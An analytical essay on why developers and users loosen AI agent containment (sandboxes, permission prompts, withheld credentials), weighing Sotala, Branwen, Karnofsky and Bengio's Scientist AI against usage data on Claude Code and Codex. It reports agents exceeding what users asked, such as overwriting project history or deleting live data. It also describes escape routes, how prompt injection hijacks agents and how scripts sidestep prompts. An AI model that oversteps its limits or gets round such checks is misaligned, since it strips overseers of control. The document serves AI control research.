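# Competitive incentives for developers to bypass sandboxing and let AI act directly on the world

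## What sandboxing restricts and why developers might drop it

Sandboxing means running software in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, that limits which files, networks and accounts the software can reach. Developers use it for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Sandboxing is one form of containment, the set of limits that people impose from outside on what an AI system can affect.

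An agent gets less done if it must wait for approval or cannot reach the database where a fault lies, so a developer in competition with others may gain by loosening these limits. This is a problem for any containment regime, meaning a set of promises, norms or laws under which all relevant developers keep their systems contained, because the regime may fail when a single developer leaves it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contains an early version of this argument, written years before the agents it now applies to existed.

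### Three limits on one agent

Suppose a company's billing software charges some customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to read the code, find and fix the fault, and run tests. Without limits, it can also do anything else the engineer's account can do, such as open unrelated files, send data to any address on the internet, delete customer records, and issue refunds.

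A sandbox takes most of that away. File isolation lets the agent edit the billing code in its project folder but blocks access to the rest of the machine. Network isolation lets it connect only to approved servers, or to none. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains why both are needed. An agent with an open network could send out the engineer's secret keys, and an agent with unrestricted access to the file system could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script that the agent writes and starts. They hold whether the agent makes a mistake or is hijacked through prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent. A sandbox cannot prevent damage inside it. The agent may still write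 a bad fix, which would harm customers once someone installs it on the live system.

A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. If the repair needs a software package from the internet, for example, work stops until the engineer sees the command and allows or refuses it. The prompt prevents only actions that she recognises as harmful and refuses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, treats the sandbox and the prompts as separate layers. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, makes a similar division and uses "containment" only for hard boundaries. A wider sense that includes prompts suits the argument about competition better, because a developer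 in a hurry can drop either the boundaries or the prompts.

The third limit is a withheld credential, such as a password, key or token that the agent never receives. If the live billing database accepts changes only from someone with the password, an agent without it cannot alter a customer's account, whatever code it writes. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. In the web version of Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox checks each delivery of code, confirming for example that it goes to the agreed branch of the project, and only then attaches the real credential. The billing agent could submit its repair this way without holding the credential. A credential can also grant limited access. A read-only password would let the agent look up the double charges but not reverse them, and Anthropic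 notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to live systems.

### A ladder of access

These limits combine into a ladder. Codex is a convenient illustration because a user can set it to any of the rungs.

| Rung | The billing job | Matching Codex setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The agent reads the code and explains the fault; the engineer makes every change | Read-only sandbox, prompts off |
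| Acting inside a sandbox | The agent edits and tests the code in its folder and cannot touch the live system | Writing limited to the workspace, prompts off |
| Acting outside with approval | The agent prepares a correction to the live database and runs it once the engineer agrees | Writing limited to the workspace, with a prompt for anything beyond it |
| Acting freely on live systems | The agent corrects the database and issues refunds; the engineer may watch | No sandbox, no prompts |

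The systems with the least access are what the older literature calls tool AI and oracle AI, which only compute results or answer questions and leave every action to people. Systems at the highest level have direct access, the ability to change things outside their sandbox without a person approving each action. Military writers describe the move to direct access as a shift from a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, to a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in.

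Bypass mode, a setting that turns off permission prompts, does not give direct access by itself, because an agent that runs without prompts in a sealed container changes nothing outside the container. OpenAI accordingly defines full access as the combination of no sandbox boundary and no prompts. Some arrangements are harder to classify. Codex has an option that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. The second agent still checks the action, but no person approves it, so whatever the first agent then does outside its sandbox counts as direct access. A sandbox whose only approved connection is to the company's live refund service also gives direct access to refunds.

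Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer's only control is an emergency off-switch. They treat the user's involvement, which the scale measures, separately from what the agent's tools can affect. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised all day and still affect very little. Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose any of the five levels for the same model, tools and environment. Developers can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action, so if the limits on an agent loosen as it improves, someone has decided to loosen them.

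### Escape and release

Most discussion of containment has concerned escape. In the blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016), who co-wrote the 2015 survey, lists escape as one of three routes by which an AI system might come to act on its own. It might escape by manipulating its guards or exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners might let it out. Or it might stay formally contained while people follow its advice so regularly that it is in control anyway.

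The second route is voluntary release, in which a system's owners decide to let it act freely. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people could lose control of AI by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Better engineering makes escape harder, but it can't stop owners from switching off the sandbox, so voluntary release needs a different remedy.

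In the third route, an engineer who approves every prompt without reading it has in practice let the agent out of the sandbox, although the settings still require human approval. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a similar, older worry about APACHE, an expert system that gave doctors medical advice. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might start to follow its recommendations automatically, and challenging them might become difficult.

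Both developers and users can decide to remove a sandbox. OpenAI ships Codex with network access off and writing limited to the project folder. It also ships a command, nicknamed "yolo" and marked as not recommended, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The engineer who runs that command on the billing job makes the choice as a user, but OpenAI had already decided, as the developer, to offer the command and what the defaults should be. The argument about competition is primarily about developers, but it also involves users because developers compete for their business.

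### The argument as Sotala and Yampolskiy made it

In the survey, Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, then at the University of Louisville, reviewed proposals for avoiding catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They used the term for AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. One family of proposals was confinement, or "boxing". Besides the familiar doubt that a box could hold an AGI much smarter than its developers, they argued that outside constraints make an AGI less useful, because "a free-acting one could serve its creators more effectively". This makes it less likely that every developer will apply them.

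Holden Karnofsky had suggested that an oracle, which looks like the easiest kind of system to contain, could be safe if it were "just a calculator", with humans taking every decision. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that its owners would be tempted to turn it into an agent. Their standard example was automated trading, where software decides in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each order. They also cited weapons. The US military was seeking to move operators of armed robots from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and Human Rights Watch had described missile defences that gave the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They generalised that any broad domain with high stakes, adversaries and a need to act rapidly will probably come under autonomous control, and that those whose opponents use autonomous systems may have little choice but to do the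 same. They thought that corporate management and fraud detection, like warfare, might also come under such control.

The survey adds that an oracle is relatively easy to convert into a free-acting system, so a developer who has built the safe version can still switch to the other. It also argues that confinement would solve the problem in general only if all successful AGI projects adopted it, at least until someone learned to build AGI that is safe without it. Finally, it reports James Miller's view that developers take more risks as their number grows, because each reasons that if it does not take a given risk, somebody else might take it first.

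This argument relies on analogies rather than measurements, and the analogies favour it. In trading and missile defence, a person often cannot react in time at all, whereas if the billing agent waits an hour for the engineer, the repair is an hour late. The argument applies to ordinary software only if such delays add up enough to decide who wins customers, or if freedom to act improves a system in ways other than speed, as the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a cautious present-day version of the argument, that those who deploy AI may face pressure to invest less in safeguards, including limits on permissions and access, when these are costly or slow to develop.

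### Reasons to let a system out

Sotala wrote in 2016 that cautious researchers achieve little by containing their own AI if another group later builds one and deliberately releases it. He gave four reasons why a group might do so.

**Profit or competition.** A business might run better with an AI in charge, and if its rivals have already made that change, it may be unable to keep up without doing the same. Sotala thought the risk of a ruinous malfunction should restrain established companies, but would also give startups an opening to overtake them by betting on autonomy. Anthropic described a similar commercial pressure in 2026, saying that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies lose more by not deploying them, until the incentives heavily favor adoption, provided the products can be made safe.

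**Moral views.** Some people may come to think it wrong to confine an AI, or feel about it as they would about a child. This must have seemed unlikely in 2016, but it seems less so now that many users form attachments to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues mention in the safety report that some people may seek to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how many would do so and whether they would have the means.

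Developers may drop sandboxing because they believe that a system is too weak to do harm, or that it shares human values. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, separates these two beliefs. Either may be correct, but a developer who stands to profit from believing its system safe may settle for thin evidence.

**Desperation.** Miller also argued that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free a dangerous system because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain ruin. Miller considered this rational for anyone who mainly values their own survival. A company about to fail faces a milder version of the same choice.

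The 2018 version adds criminal and terrorist purposes. Competition is the only one of these motives that requires a rival. The others matter because, even in a market that penalized recklessness, they could produce an unrestricted developer, one that gives a capable system direct access to the world while other developers keep theirs contained.

### Four premises

Put as a chain of claims that evidence can bear on, the argument runs:

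1. Restrictions on an AI system cost speed or usefulness.
2. A developer gains over its rivals by removing them.
3. Some developer will remove them.
4. One such developer is enough to defeat a containment regime.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A prompt that delays the billing engineer by ten minutes may also prevent the deletion of a year of invoices, and a developer whose agents delete invoices will lose customers to one whose agents do not. The third can be true even if the second is false, given the other motives Sotala lists. The fourth depends on what the freed system can do. An unrestricted billing agent can wreck one company's accounts, but everybody else is about as safe as before. Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind an AGI that could do catastrophic damage, so applying their conclusion to weaker systems requires further argument.

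They still valued confinement "as a first line of defense" for a project that reaches AGI unexpectedly, has spent little on security, and has a system still limited enough for a box to hold. They wanted such teams to have off-the-shelf confinement software that was easy and cheap to use, though they feared that a team running it might think it had done its duty. Software like that directly weakens the first premise. Anthropic has since released its sandboxing software for others to adopt, and says one advantage is that an agent inside a firm boundary can work with far fewer interruptions. A developer who uses it can drop many permission prompts and still keep the agent away from live systems.

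## How much speed a restriction costs

The first premise, that restrictions make agents slower or less useful, covers several effects that change in different ways as agents improve. The most familiar is the wait for approval. The billing engineer may need only ten seconds to read a prompt, but if she has gone home, the agent waits until morning.

Someone also has to configure access to each new server, folder or account. Suppose it takes two hours to give the billing agent safe access to a payment provider's test system. For a single one-hour job, this triples the total time. Spread over 240 such jobs, it adds half a minute to each. Configuration therefore slows new and varied work the most.

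Some tasks are impossible without a network or live data. For example, an isolated agent can't reproduce a double charge that happens only when a bank's server responds late. Developers can often supply a copy of the data or a simulated server instead, but these take work to build, and developers still have to deal with any fault that appears only in the real system.

Finally, a restricted agent loses chances to learn from acting. An agent that issues refunds can find out which customers complain again. If it only drafts refunds for staff to send, it gets that information late or never, unless someone records it and passes it back.

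### Approval time when agents get faster

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one step of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time the step takes, and s is the factor by which it speeds up. Removing the step reduces the formula to 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose an agent works on a task for 50 minutes and people spend 10 minutes approving its actions. Approval takes one sixth of the hour, so removing it makes the task 1.2 times as fast. That is a modest gain, but it grows as the agent improves:

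| Agent's working time | Total with approval | Total without approval | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 5 minutes (ten times faster) | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
| 0.5 minutes (a hundred times faster) | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 21 times |

If a developer makes the agent a hundred times faster but keeps the approvals, the whole task gets done less than six times as fast. This is the best reason to expect pressure on restrictions to increase even if they don't get stricter.

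The example assumes that approval takes ten minutes no matter how fast the agent works. That is reasonable if a faster agent takes the same actions, but people may give it larger jobs with more actions to approve.

It also assumes that all work stops during approval. In practice, an engineer can run several agents, so that one works while another waits, and the limit becomes how fast she can review. If each review takes ten minutes, she can approve six tasks an hour, while an agent that needs half a minute per task could finish 120. Keeping up with that agent would take twenty reviewers. Hiring them would avoid the delay, but their wages would become a cost of the restriction.

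The most important assumption is that approval prevents no mistakes. Suppose instead that some tasks contain an error a reviewer would catch, and that each uncaught error takes people five hours to repair. Removing approval saves ten minutes per task for all three agents in the table, so it loses time overall if more than one task in thirty contains such an error. This threshold is the same for faster agents, even though their proportional gain looks much larger.

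### Gwern Branwen's two arguments

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, applies Amdahl's law to human oversight. The essay replies to people who hoped to avoid the dangers of agents by building only tool AI. Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are worth more economically and because acting makes them more intelligent.

If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in its decisions, speeding up the software can at most double the speed of those decisions while that person stays involved. Branwen thinks that no profitable high-frequency trading firm could have many people involved in its trading decisions, and mentions Knight Capital, a firm whose software failed disastrously.

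People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Chess is a favourable example for this argument, however, because the program has all the information that bears on the next move. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete a table may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the auditors need the table next week.

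The last part of the economic argument is that customers would rather have a job done for them than get good advice on how to do it, so a product that does the whole job will tend to beat one that helps with it. Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

Branwen's second, less obvious argument is that a system that chooses its own actions also becomes better at answering questions, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line. If it can choose which points to ask about, which researchers call active learning, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only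 about ten. Real problems rarely allow so large a saving, but the principle applies widely.

Branwen's other examples involve learning from results. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips an object, so it produces hardly any successes to learn from. An arm that repeatedly tries its best guess and learns from the result can make progress. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. YouTube switched its recommender from predicting the next video to learning from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years".

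These examples support training systems to act, but most do not support removing a sandbox. Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list happen inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an input to examine or which examples to train on. AlphaGo's self-play needed only a simulated board. A coding agent can write a fix, run the tests and try again inside a sandbox, where a failed attempt harms nobody. YouTube is a better example of needing the outside world, because nobody has a simulator that accurately predicts how millions of viewers will behave. The second argument shows a large disadvantage in limiting a system to pure question-answering, and a smaller one in keeping an agent sandboxed. How much a sandbox holds an agent back depends on how well developers can imitate the part of the world in which it will work.

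### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does.

That is correct for the best possible agent, but developers have to use the agent that their training produces. Branwen says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that learning to act can take much more computation, and sometimes more data. On a fixed budget, a developer might have to choose between a good tool and a mediocre agent.

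Restricting an agent's access also gives more assurance than relying on its restraint. With a read-only password, the engineer knows the agent can't delete her invoices, whereas if she gives it write access, she has to trust it not to.

This difference affects how people use the two systems. The proof leaves that out because it compares them in identical circumstances, but Anthropic's remark that companies can deploy a read-only agent far more broadly suggests their circumstances would differ. A hospital might let a read-only system see every record but limit a system that can alter records to a single ward. The read-only system could then be more useful overall, even though each restriction by itself only removes options.

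### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known defence of tool AI in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting it. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to accept or ignore it.

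Karnofsky described both agents and tools as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a system that does only the calculation. On this view, all the intelligence is in the calculation, so a tool is slower than an agent only by the time people take to act on its advice.

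Branwen's second argument challenges this separation, since a system may need to act to calculate well. Karnofsky had considered a version of that objection, and replied that a tool would treat its existing data as fixed and could recommend how to collect more if it needed them. People could let the tool skip particular review steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This would reduce the delay caused by the restriction over time, although a tool that skips enough reviews becomes an agent.

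Karnofsky also considered whether developers might build agents to outrace other teams, and did not rule it out. He thought that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He argued for tools mainly on safety grounds and left the competitive problem to whoever designs those measures.

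Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that tool AI was harder to build than it sounded and was not obviously how developers would or should build AGI, according to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* Contrary to Karnofsky's forecast, the leading companies now sell agents. Karnofsky's technical point has held up better. Codex can work as a tool or as an agent, depending on its settings, so developers could have kept to tools but mostly chose not to.

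Some writers still expected tools to do well commercially. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a collection of specialised AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Branwen, who disagrees, describes Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a powerful system that does not act is the "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It has two parts: a world model that produces theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training gives it no feedback from the effects of its answers on the world.

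The proposal keeps some of the benefit of active learning without letting the system act. The AI identifies experiments whose results would best distinguish between competing theories, and people perform or simulate them and add the results to the data. The system still chooses what to learn from, as in Branwen's account, but every round has to wait for people. That wait hardly matters for a three-week cell culture, but it would take up most of the time in debugging software, where a test might take seconds.

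The proposal also includes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which could make other systems faster. The guardrail would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it could need a lot of computing power.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader objected that the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. The same reader also expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. Another replied that a system is much less likely to become a dangerous agent if its training does not reward it for causing particular outcomes, even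 if people later act on what it tells them.

Another objection is that agency is useful, so a non-agentic system may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, for example at finding a cure for cancer. If competition or a customer sets the level a developer has to reach, the restriction would then raise the developer's computing costs. The commenter who made this objection thought that experiments might be needed to find out by how much.

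Those experiments have not yet settled the matter. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a formal safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. They prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small. The proof does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the crucial step of preparing the training data.

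The paper also acknowledges that the design limits how the predictor can improve. Training may not reward it for the effects of its deployed answers, which rules out the method that improved YouTube's recommendations. People can add any effects they later observe to a larger dataset for a future training run, so the system can still learn from what happened after its earlier answers, but only as a record of events and only after a delay.

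LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, it concerns the quality of predictions, whereas the trade-off in the first premise is between safety and getting things done. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions of the system.

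The programme is funded but has no working product yet. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Until then, nobody can compare a Scientist AI with a commercial agent on the same work, so how much slower it is remains unknown.

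### When a restriction costs little

Amdahl's law also implies that approval adds little delay when other steps are slow. Branwen's own example of a tool is a system that predicts which chemicals might make useful drugs, leaving doctors to run the trials. If a trial takes a year, ten minutes of approval adds about one part in 50,000. Customers can also set the pace. If a company releases new billing software every Friday, the engineer can approve Tuesday's repair on Thursday without delaying the release. Approval may matter more as companies automate the slow steps around the agent, because it will then take up a larger share of the total time.

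Reversible work needs fewer approvals. Engineers keep earlier versions of their code, so an agent can make a hundred edits in a separate copy, and the engineer can discard them all if she dislikes the result. She only needs to approve steps that are hard to undo, such as installing the new code on the live system or sending refunds.

Batch approval helps when the individual decisions are small. Twenty prompts spread over an hour interrupt the engineer twenty times, and each one stops the agent until she responds. If the agent collects its requests and presents them together at the end, she can review them in one sitting. But she may then reject an early step that much of the later work depends on. She may also skim a long list, though that can happen with single prompts too, as the behaviour of Claude Code users shows.

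Automated checks could do the most to reduce the speed developers gain by removing a restriction. The fastest agent in the table works for half a minute, so removing ten minutes of human approval makes its task 21 times as fast. If a six-second software check replaced that approval, removing the check would make the task only 1.2 times as fast, and developers would have much less reason to do so. But the check saves time by taking people out of the decision, so the safety of an agent on live systems would then depend on how good the check is.

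## What programmers do when permission checks slow them down

Programmers who use coding agents decide many times a day whether to accept a permission check or remove it. Their choices are the most direct evidence on whether people remove restrictions to work faster. Most of the measurements come from Anthropic, which can see the settings its customers choose in Claude Code but also has a commercial interest in the product.

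### The modes of Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code defaulted to manual approval, in which it asks before editing a file or running any but a few harmless commands. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls this a safe default but notes that it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away.

In sandbox mode, the agent runs commands without asking, within limits on files and network connections. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. But the sandbox takes time to configure. Bypass mode removes the prompts without adding any limits. The command that starts it includes the word "dangerously", and Anthropic advises against using the mode outside isolated environments.

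Auto mode replaces the person with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program allows edits to project files, which users can review and undo, and actions that can't change anything. A second AI model judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts the user.

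| Mode | When the billing agent wants to run a command | What it costs the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | It waits until she agrees | Interruptions, and long runs while she is away |
| Sandbox | It runs the command within fixed limits | Time spent configuring access |
| Bypass | It runs the command with all the access she has | Every check, unless she has isolated the agent herself |
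| Auto | It runs the command unless the second model objects | Her own say over each action |

Auto mode gives an agent direct access if the agent runs outside a sandbox, as does Codex's option of review by a second agent. It is more restrictive than bypass mode but less restrictive than manual approval, so the effect of switching to it depends on which mode an engineer used before.

### How many users drop the prompts

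Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same in practice, since a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

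None of these figures measures the share of work that agents do without limits. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. The 25% counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users count for more, and an unknown number of those sessions ran in containers, where bypass mode is fairly safe. The rules are more informative than these figures because an engineer who allows every Python program still has manual approval on in her settings, but the agent can get around most of the prompts by writing a script.

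Users also loosen the limits with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this rise may be because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop". But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which shows that people follow the work but not that they would notice a harmful command in the second before it runs.

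People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that, among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Long tasks have more steps to approve, so approval takes the most time on the work that people would most like to hand over.

### Whether users read what they approve

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, and it takes such rates as a sign of fatigue. The rates alone are weak evidence, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them concerned harmless commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports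 that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. However, people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

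The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment where a disaster wouldn't have hurt them. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. They refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain that fall, since the stakes were low throughout. Testers who approve everything may also get through the most prompts, though, which could help explain it.

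People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independent experiment by Yan (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, so the 13.6% in Anthropic's study can't be a fixed limit on human attention. The lower figure probably has more to do with long sessions full of technical commands, whereas Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language.

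Yan also tested having a model approve some actions and refer the rest to the participant. Participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of these. Seeing fewer routine prompts did not make them noticeably stricter about the others. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

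Surveys of programmers are consistent with this, though they rely on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes went straight to bypass mode. But about three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access.

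Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were about as likely to do this (61%) as the others (67%), a difference well within chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check requests less, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards.

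Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Some of them may have learned of a problem because they approved carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving less carefully than others for six of the seven types of action. Neither survey used a representative sample. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study, found even less reading. Only three of its 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

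### Whether auto mode is safer

The paid testers are a low standard for comparison. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode's check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the checking model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to clean up a code change, for example, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At the time, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

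The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the check is better than constant clicking, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. How much 11% matters depends on how often agents attempt such commands. If an agent tried ten in a year, and the check had an independent 89% chance of stopping each, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one got through.

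Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

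Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and that alone could explain the difference. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 manual sessions in total but 1,000 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic reported harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode. It would also help to know whether similar people used the two modes for similar work.

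Even if the rates are right, auto mode could increase total harm by leading people to run more sessions. Serious accidents are about 2.6 times as frequent per session in manual mode as in auto mode. If people who no longer have to click through permission checks run more than 2.6 times as many sessions of the same kind, they will cause more serious accidents than before.

### Whether it is faster

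According to Anthropic, auto mode users at its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits to a project). In its post, Anthropic doesn't explain how it compared them with other users or say whether they already shipped more before switching to auto mode.

Part of Anthropic's 25% probably reflects who changes the permission mode rather than the effect of changing it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers when the company introduced such agents. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the agent they studied than engineers who had created none. They also estimated that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agent. Since that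 is the gain from adopting an agent at all, it would be surprising if changing its permission mode added a similar gain.

Answering prompts also seems to take too little time to account for most of a 25% gain. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, a programmer who answered a hundred a day would lose 13 minutes, or about 3% of an eight-hour day. Most of the gain would have to come from agents working while their users are in a meeting or asleep, or from users handing over larger jobs, both of which are plausible.

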